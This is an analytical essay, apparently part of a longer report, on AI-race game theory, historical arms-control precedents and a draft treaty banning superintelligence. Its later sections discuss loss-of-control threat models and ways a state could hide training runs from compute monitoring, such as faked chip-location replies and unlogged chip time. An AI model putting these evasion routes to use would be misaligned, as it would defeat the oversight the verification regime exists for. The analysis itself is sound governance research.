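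Progress on alignment also affects the game. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, reducing the risk from 15 to 9 per cent turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that had trusted each other to hold back might then both start racing, despite a 9 per cent chance of disaster. Krueger made a similar point about the "ditch of danger", where a system becomes worth using before it is trustworthy. Progress on alignment can therefore make the institutional problem harder for a time, because a treaty that countries had kept out of fear would need enforcement once the fear subsided.

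Which side of the threshold we are on depends on what the people in charge believe. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have only said that it is not zero. Among more than 2,700 AI researchers surveyed, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. With a threshold of 10 per cent, these experts are divided about which game this is, and none of them decides whether a government signs a treaty.

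### When one side is ahead

The survey figures come from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to justify a 15 per cent risk of losing control in a more detailed model. In this model, a country either races, accepting that risk, or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A country that pauses may still finish first, but racing improves its odds. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be much greater than 1.

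Suppose two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes the entire prize, and there is little doubt that the technology is feasible. According to Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they are in the equivalent of a stag hunt. Above that, each should pause whatever the other does.

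If losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good, the model puts equal countries in a stag hunt. Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader should pause, because it will probably win anyway. But the country behind can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it finds that worth the danger. In this situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", a cautious leader can't bring about restraint alone, even if both countries agree on how bad a disaster would be.

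If a country that lost safely still got 30 per cent of the value of a win, the laggard in this example would have less to gain from winning and would do better to pause as well. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore reduce the need for enforcement, if the laggard believed it.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would favour a moratorium. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's order on AI safety that year and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain. This evidence is weak because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and a government can sign a statement about catastrophic risks without giving up anything it wants. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge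 that elections may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of an AI race with more than two competitors. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

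Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In the first case, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity and μ is the highest capability a team can have, which shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. With e and μ both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the consequences of winning with poor precautions. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

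The danger is greater when teams know their rivals' capabilities. With the same values and an enmity of 1, two such teams face a 67 per cent chance of disaster, and five face an 83 per cent chance. The strongest team always wins, but if it knows that a rival is close behind, it cuts precautions just enough to stay ahead.

Adding teams always increases the danger when teams know everything or nothing about one another's capabilities and their own. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer. This is because only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

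In this model, knowing how close a rival is increases the danger. This does not show that inspections are dangerous, because an inspector under a treaty reports whether a rival is complying. Inspectors might well learn both, but a treaty could limit what they pass on. In practice, each side probably has only a rough idea of how close the other is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that people can count missiles but not AI capability, and that tests of capability are often wrong. They see this uncertainty as itself dangerous, because two countries that misjudge their relative strength may both expect to win a war.

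The model also leaves out the decision whether to build. Every team builds and chooses only how carefully, so the results describe the race that follows when restraint fails. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to modelling that decision. It finds that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when their number is below a critical level, and that above this level they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Racing in a crowded market is therefore not evidence that firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI.

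### Breaking out of an agreement

Even if two countries agreed to hold back, either might later back out. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this objection in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that a lead of a few months could bring lasting economic and military dominance. Each side would be tempted to leave the agreement and would fear that the other was about to, and he thinks leaving to race ahead, or "breakout", would be too easy.

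Aschenbrenner thinks that an agreement on AI would resemble complete nuclear disarmament, in which a country that secretly kept a few bombs would have enormous power. The United States and the Soviet Union did not face this danger when they cut their arsenals in the 1980s, because each kept thousands of warheads and neither could have gained a decisive advantage by secretly building more.

In the formula's terms, Aschenbrenner is saying that whatever makes governments raise their estimate of q also makes them raise W. If W triples while D stays the same, a threshold of 10 per cent rises to 25 per cent, so a government could become much more worried about AI and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

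*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) compares the AI race with fishing. Overfishing becomes less profitable as the fish run out, and boats that meet every season can punish one another, so a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt over time. A lead in AI doesn't lose its value in this way, and the race may happen only once, leaving no later chance to punish. The essay concedes, however, that the dilemma lasts only as long as both players believe they can race and win.

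This concession is the first part of the reply to Aschenbrenner. A country benefits from breaking out only if it keeps control of what it builds. In Carlsmith's example, a country that breaks out gives up a position worth 72 for one worth 50. Breaking out tempts a government that believes it can align a superhuman agent quickly, but a government that thinks it would probably fail has nothing to gain. So the stability of an agreement depends on whether fear of the technology or desire for it grows faster, and Aschenbrenner does not show that desire will grow faster.

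The second part of the reply is that breaking out takes time. Carlsmith thinks that, for at least a few years, a large coalition could monitor computing power well enough to be reasonably confident that nobody was building a world-ending system. A country that expelled the inspectors would still need time to rebuild its data centres, which other countries could threaten to attack. He suggests building approved data centres in places that are easy to attack.

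Improvements in algorithms are harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research might slow during a pause, since experiments also need computing power, but AI systems that help with research could speed it up. If the computing power needed halved every four months instead, the project with a tenth would need only about 13 months. Breaking out is therefore slower than Aschenbrenner suggests, but it becomes easier the longer an agreement lasts, unless the limits on computing power tighten.

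Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States and its allies to gain a lead of perhaps two years, use some of it for safety, and offer China a deal once the outcome is clear. His objection to treaties, that a decisive prize destabilises any arrangement, applies to this plan too, because the prospect of such a lead gives the country behind a reason to act before it is too late. Rendall and colleagues note that states have often started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that either country would lightly attack a nuclear power over computer research, but think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the risk of desperate attacks, and also warns that China could erase the lead by stealing American algorithms.

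### Many parties and many years

The more parties there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back, even if each one is dependable. Suppose ten builders have agreed to hold back, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

The number of rivals affects each builder's decision as well as the final result. In Carlsmith's example, a country should hold back if it is more than 37 per cent confident that its rival will too. If it has nine rivals, and a single defector does as much damage as before, it needs the same confidence that all nine will hold back, so each must seem about 90 per cent reliable. A group of ten can therefore fail to hold back even though any two of its members would have done so in a two-country race.

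The number of builders that matter may be small. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace asks what exactly makes coordination so hard, given that four of the people caught up in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. But adding years lowers the chance that every builder holds off, just as adding builders does. If five builders are each 99 per cent reliable in any one year, the chance that all of them hold off for ten years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent. Over 30 years it falls to 22 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of getting through ten years, each builder would have to be about 99.9 per cent reliable every year.

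The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. A shared scare might improve the odds by making every government more careful at once, while a discovery that seemed to make superhuman agents safe could tempt all of them to defect in the same month. If one defection led the others to follow, the figures above would not change, because the first defection already counts as failure.

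A defection need not end in disaster if others notice it in time. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models a long series of decisions in which audits detect 80 per cent of the cheating they examine. If inspectors stopped 80 per cent of lapses before a dangerous training run finished, ten builders who were each 95 per cent reliable would in effect be 99 per cent reliable, and the chance that none of them completed such a run would rise from 60 to 90 per cent.

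Young also shows that cooperation can last if the future punishment for cheating outweighs the immediate gain. That works while a cheat still has something to lose, such as access to shared research or computing power. It would not work on a country that already controlled a superhuman agent, because nobody could punish it. It would also fail on a country that had lost control of its agent, because punishment would come too late.

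## How nuclear weapons, biological weapons and embryo editing were restrained

The payoffs in a model of a race are guesses, so history gives better evidence of what people do when they have to give something up. Three cases come up often in arguments about AI. Governments limited nuclear and biological weapons by treaty, though only the nuclear treaty has inspectors. Scientific opinion and national laws have discouraged people from making gene-edited babies. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), which considers how the law might treat a superintelligence, cites biological weapons and human cloning as existing red lines.

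### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else to make them, and every other member promises not to make or acquire any (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). In return, the other members get a right to civilian nuclear power and help in developing it. All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

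Many countries could have built nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, President Kennedy said in 1963, when four countries had them, that he could imagine "15 or 20 or 25 nations" having them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who helps run a grant programme on nuclear risk, traces Kennedy's forecast to a secret study that named eight countries as possible nuclear powers by 1973. Only two of them, China and Israel, had the bomb by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any.

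The treaty may have been less effective than the gap between forecast and outcome suggests, because the forecasters could have been wrong. Robichaud thinks many of them assumed that the barriers to a bomb were technical, when most countries that could have built one weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against it. The superpowers offered their allies protection on condition that they did without a bomb. Exporters agreed to restrict sensitive equipment. Over time, most governments also came to see nuclear weapons as having little value for them. The Foreign Policy Association (2026) describes the result as voluntary self-restriction, which countries keep up because they feel safer with it than without it. This is roughly the cooperative outcome of a stag hunt.

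The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from power stations to bombs. Under a basic agreement, its inspectors see the materials and sites that a country declares. This system was clearly too weak by the 1990s, when the agency learned that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA then drew up stricter rules that give inspectors wider access, and about 140 states have accepted them. Robichaud still thinks a careful, patient cheat would probably succeed, because a member may legally enrich uranium for power stations until it is very close to having a weapon.

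India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they built their weapons without breaking it. North Korea did sign, but *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) describes how, in December 2002, it cut the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors out. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea counted the time that had passed before it suspended an earlier withdrawal. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the country now has about 60 warheads.

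North Korea's nuclear weapons have brought it years of United Nations sanctions and left its neighbours under a lasting threat. Other suspected cheats fared worse, with Israel bombing reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. No breach has led to a nuclear war, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty still has about 190 members, but it is under strain. SIPRI reports that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

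### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Members may still grow dangerous germs to develop vaccines and defences, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on its staff's intentions.

Any country with a modern pharmaceutical industry has much of the equipment needed to make biological weapons. The United States had a large programme until President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969. This was a small sacrifice for a country with nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers had heard the argument that such a country gained little from biological weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

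The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. While the convention was coming into force, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

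In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention 17 years earlier. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

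No country imposed serious penalties for the breach, and its known victims were Soviet citizens. The outcome could have been far worse, but the Soviet leadership kept control of its weapons and never used them in a war. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. Inspections in the 1970s might therefore have reassured the Soviets about American compliance as well as exposing their own violations. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing defence work and commercial secrets.

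### Heritable editing of human embryos

CRISPR is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place so that scientists can change the sequence there. Doctors already use it to treat patients, whose children do not inherit the changes. But a person who grows from an edited embryo can pass the changes on. No worldwide treaty forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that doing so is illegal in many countries, including the United States, and that national academies and professional bodies have largely agreed that nobody should do it yet. Many places allow scientists to edit embryos for research, as long as nobody implants them.

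The scientists object mainly on practical grounds. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and it may edit some of an embryo's cells but not others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells does not show that the rest are sound.

Many people could try to edit embryos. One entrepreneur estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, and fertility clinics already have much of the equipment needed. No international inspectors look for edited pregnancies, so compliance depends on national regulators, hospital ethics committees and scientists' fear for their reputations. Patent holders also help a little. The Broad Institute, for example, licenses several CRISPR tools but forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes.

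In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had secretly edited embryos that became twin girls. *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (Mullin, 2025) reports that he edited three embryos in all, hoping to make the children immune to HIV, and served three years in prison for illegal medical practices. Scientists condemned the births as reckless and unethical (NPR, *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot*, 2025). Nobody had stopped the pregnancies, and the deterrent came afterwards, from the prison sentence and the disgrace. The breach left three children with risks that nobody can fully assess.

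The ban was still in place in 2026, but people were challenging it openly. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the American rules could change because the Trump administration disliked regulation and supported fertility treatments such as IVF. Three start-ups had shown interest in editing embryos for pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that Tie's new company aimed to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) had described new research on embryos at the single-cell stage in June. Stein (2025) reported that He Jiankui, who was out of prison, had vowed to resume his work.

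In one respect, this precedent is weaker than it looks, because it restrains use while the research that would make use attractive continues. An equivalent restraint on AI would limit the release of a system but leave developers free to build it.

### Surveys of technologies that people held back

These three cases are famous, so a longer list might give a fairer picture of how often restraint works. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) provides one in response to people who think valuable technology always gets built. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and human genetic modification. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to splice DNA between species organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments, then agreed on rules for resuming them. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although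 the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces that are "feebler than commonly thought". Even small obstacles can cause long delays. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace also says that countries with different cultures have often become similarly cautious without negotiating. One of her examples is embryo editing, which she thinks would make a country more competitive.

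That example is overstated, because countries that held back from embryo editing have so far given up very little. A 2019 analysis cited by Undark estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who, without editing, would be almost certain to pass on one of 19 genetic disorders. Most other couples at risk can screen their embryos. One biotech founder told a meeting in 2025 that heritable editing was therefore useful only for enhancement, such as smarter or taller children, but experts doubt that it would work for a trait as complex as intelligence.

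Nuclear power is a troubling precedent because public fear and regulation slowed the building of power stations in several countries while the superpowers accumulated tens of thousands of warheads. If restraint on AI followed the same pattern, customers would lose useful products while military laboratories would keep developing AI.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveyed a wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments considered but abandoned radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft, and a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered ended without a bomb. Elsewhere, Maas says he has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which need further study.

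He argues that we underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace and people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He finds at least a few cases in which governments gave up something promising because of its risks, their treaty commitments or public pressure. He considers the record imperfect but better than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests.

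Some of Maas's cases may have less to do with restraint than he suggests. He attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to buyers' belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. He writes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weak or missing for AI, whose developers can sell each model while they work on the next.

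### How many failures a ban can survive

Between a quarter and a third of the nuclear programmes in Maas's survey succeeded, if ten of them produced a bomb (those of today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa). That counts as a good result for nuclear weapons, but the same rate would be a disaster for a ban on superintelligence if the ban's advocates are right that a single system could end human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that the NPT limits a threat that already exists, while a ban on superintelligence has to prevent one from existing.

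Since the NPT opened for signature, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, an average of one country every 14 or 15 years. India was the first, in 1974, so a ban on superintelligence with the same record would have failed after six years. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) notes that defenders of the NPT care about how fast weapons spread as well as how many countries have them. A ban on superintelligence that eventually failed might likewise be worth having, because six more years could be very valuable to alignment researchers.

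The nuclear regime also improved after failures. India's test led exporters to tighten their controls, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to stricter inspections. Robichaud draws the encouraging lesson that weak early rules can grow stronger, but he says this took three decades and several shocks. People designing an AI ban could learn from a training run that inspectors caught in time, but they could not count on having that chance if a run finished.

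Biological weapons are the closest precedent on this point, because one release of a contagious germ could kill people in every country. That is discouraging, since the Biological Weapons Convention failed to prevent or even detect an enormous Soviet violation for most of two decades. The world escaped the worst because the Soviet government made germ weapons but never decided to use them. A superhuman agent that its makers could not control might act without anyone deciding to use it. Embryo editing is the least similar to AI in this respect. A few unauthorised births would harm the children concerned, but any harmful changes would take generations to spread.

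The nuclear proposal that most resembles a ban on superintelligence is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviets rejected the plan because they thought it would preserve America's lead. The same work argues that the later NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage would invite the same refusal.

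The draft treaty on superintelligence cites a more encouraging example of an early ban, the 1995 protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people. Governments adopted it before armies had made such lasers a normal part of war. The protocol shows that states can forbid a weapon in advance, but blinding lasers offered no decisive advantage, so it is weak evidence that states would give up something that did.

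### Whether building harms the builder

Nuclear weapons strengthen the country that owns them, but Grace argues that a sufficiently dangerous AI would not. She describes a "suicide race" between two players, in which everyone loses everything if either player builds the AI. Even if one player plans to build it, that gives the other no reason to do the same. She compares this to eating sand, which people avoid without a treaty because nearly everyone knows it would do them no good. If superhuman AI were as plainly harmful to its maker, spreading accurate information would achieve much of what a treaty would.

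Grace concedes that few people are so pessimistic, and her milder versions of the game depend on the chance of disaster. The comparison with nuclear weapons can therefore mislead in either direction. According to the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Robichaud thinks the Baruch Plan failed partly because neither Stalin nor President Truman saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Leaders who feared a superhuman agent would have a motive for restraint that Stalin and Truman lacked, but leaders who expected to control it would reason much as Stalin did.

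Biological weapons are also the closest parallel to superhuman AI in the danger they pose to their builders. A contagious germ can infect the army that releases it, and the anthrax released at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. This danger helped make such weapons unattractive to generals, but it restrains only builders who recognise it. It did not stop the Soviet programme, whose managers thought they could handle the germs and believed that their rivals were making them too. With embryo editing, the physical risk falls on the child, so legal penalties were needed to deter scientists.

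A would-be AI builder also has more to give up than the signatories of either weapons treaty did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the possible loss of life from AI to that from nuclear and biological weapons, and the income lost by restricting AI to that lost under environmental rules. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is not itself a weapon and that most of its uses will probably be commercial. This makes the NPT's central bargain hard to copy. Diplomats could promise civilian nuclear power to states that gave up the bomb because inspectors can roughly distinguish civilian from military nuclear work. There is no agreement on which AI work is unsafe, and a civilian system with the wrong goals could be as dangerous as a military one.

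Embryo editing is the best guide to the pressure a ban on AI would face, because most of the organizations building AI are companies. Scientists can legally work on almost every step of embryo editing short of a pregnancy, and investors can fund companies that hope to change the law. An AI ban that left work just short of a superhuman agent legal and profitable would create a similar lobby with far more money.

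### How hard the ingredients are to get

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few plants can produce, so inspectors have a manageable number of places to watch. Robichaud thinks computing power is the most likely equivalent for AI, because the most capable models need expensive clusters of computers that outsiders can locate. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed also compare advanced chips with bomb material. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent on this point. Embryo editing and biological weapons offer little help, because CRISPR is cheap and germs multiply by themselves.

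AI resembles nuclear weapons only in part. Inspectors can measure the physical difference between uranium enriched for a bomb and reactor fuel, but a chip training a dangerous model looks just like one answering customers' questions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries, although far fewer can afford the largest training runs.

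Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some ability to make a bomb quickly in case they ever want one, which the NPT allows. Under a ban on superhuman AI, a country with large civilian data centres would be in a similar position. Its position would improve over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of material for a warhead. If that continues for long enough, controlling AI would become less like controlling uranium and more like controlling germs, where inspectors would have to watch ordinary laboratories and guess the intentions of the people inside.

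## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence from being built

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. In October a public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people including researchers and public figures, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be developed safely and kept under control.

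In November four MIRI staff members published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would put such a ban into effect. They saw no political will for it yet and offered it as a goal to work towards. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

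### The terms

The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to cover the whole world, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an Executive Council. The council would act only by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would keep records, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

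MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this arrangement to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Germany. In its scenario, one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. The comparison explains why enemies might cooperate, but it gives less reason to expect that they would do so for long. By MIRI's own dates, none of the seven alliances it lists lasted more than about ten years, and most formed against an enemy that was already fighting. The ban might have to last for decades, and many governments doubt the danger.

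The main limits are compute thresholds, which cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, to modify a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas operations are easy to count. They set the ban at about a third of the operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used to train its V3 model. For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to show the inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars. The last limit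 is there because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments cannot take them back, but governments can stop people from making large changes to them.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft would give each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. The threshold is 16 because a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the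 most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on them.

The treaty would also ban research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach this research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

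Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and they could face sanctions or, as a last resort, attack. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but only after giving up its large clusters and chip-making equipment. These exit terms are stricter than those of the nuclear treaty, which North Korea left in a day while keeping its reactor, but someone would still have to enforce them.

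The treaty has no expiry date. The drafters suggest lifting the ban once alignment researchers have a several-year record of success and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They also want controls against misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. They do not list public support as a condition, although the October statement does.

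### One violation from detection to response

Suppose a member without a seat on the Council hides 1,000 H100s in a disused factory and starts a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit. At the speed the drafters assume, the cluster would cross the limit after 12 days and finish the run in a little over three years.

Satellites would probably miss an unregistered site with 1,000 H100s, which use less than a megawatt. They can identify sites with more than 10,000 chips by their size, heat and power lines. Sales records are more promising, since they might show chips that appear in no register. A technician might also report the site. The treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prohibited this, and members would have to offer asylum to the technician and their family.

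Suppose the United States learns of the site and complains. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the government must then open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, foreign officials may watch the building and search vehicles leaving it. If the Council decides at once, inspectors could be inside about a week after the complaint.

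If they find the cluster, the Council can demand the chips, impose closer monitoring or call for sanctions. A government that still refused to stop could face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of the chips and air strikes. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. As precedents, the draft cites the Stuxnet computer virus, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

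A week is fast enough to stop a training run that takes three years. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish the same run in 12 days, but a site that large is very hard to hide.

The procedure works much worse if China or the United States violates the treaty. The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so either government could veto an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block action over biological weapons. To compensate, the draft has each of the two run its own intelligence effort and lets a member take Protective Actions without the Council's permission. The Council would review such an attack afterwards, but the attacker would again have a veto. Enforcement between the two countries most able to build superintelligence therefore depends on good intelligence and a willingness to threaten a nuclear power.

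### Checking what chips are doing

Inspectors would also have to monitor the registered chips, which could be used to train a forbidden model while appearing to serve customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) begins with ways to make sure the chips stay where they are. Inspectors can count them and install cameras. Alternatively, each chip could prove its location by replying to servers around the world, since a very quick reply shows that the chip is close to the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the replies from another location.

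Inspectors could use the operator's records to check what the chips are doing. The operator would log every job, the inspectors would repeat a sample to see whether the results match, and the operator would then show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. Larger data centres would need more exact records, because a run of 10^24 operations would take about 3 per cent of a year's work by 1,000 H100s but only 0.03 per cent of a year's work by 100,000.

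That is a very small error to catch. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose similar audits for AI companies that agree to slow down, and think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. This might be accurate enough to check how a company divides its computing power between research and customers. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 6 per cent of a year's work would be enough for more than 180 runs at the treaty's limit.

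Scher and Thiergart describe how physically restricting the connections between chips would help. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a trained model to answer questions mostly send and receive text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Running full time, a single group would need about three months to reach 10^24 operations and 25 years to reach 10^26. If the operator could hide only 6 per cent of a group's work, even the smaller run would take more than four years. Neither method is adequate alone, but together they might be, as long as nobody finds a way to train models over slow connections. The treaty would ban research on such training partly for this reason.

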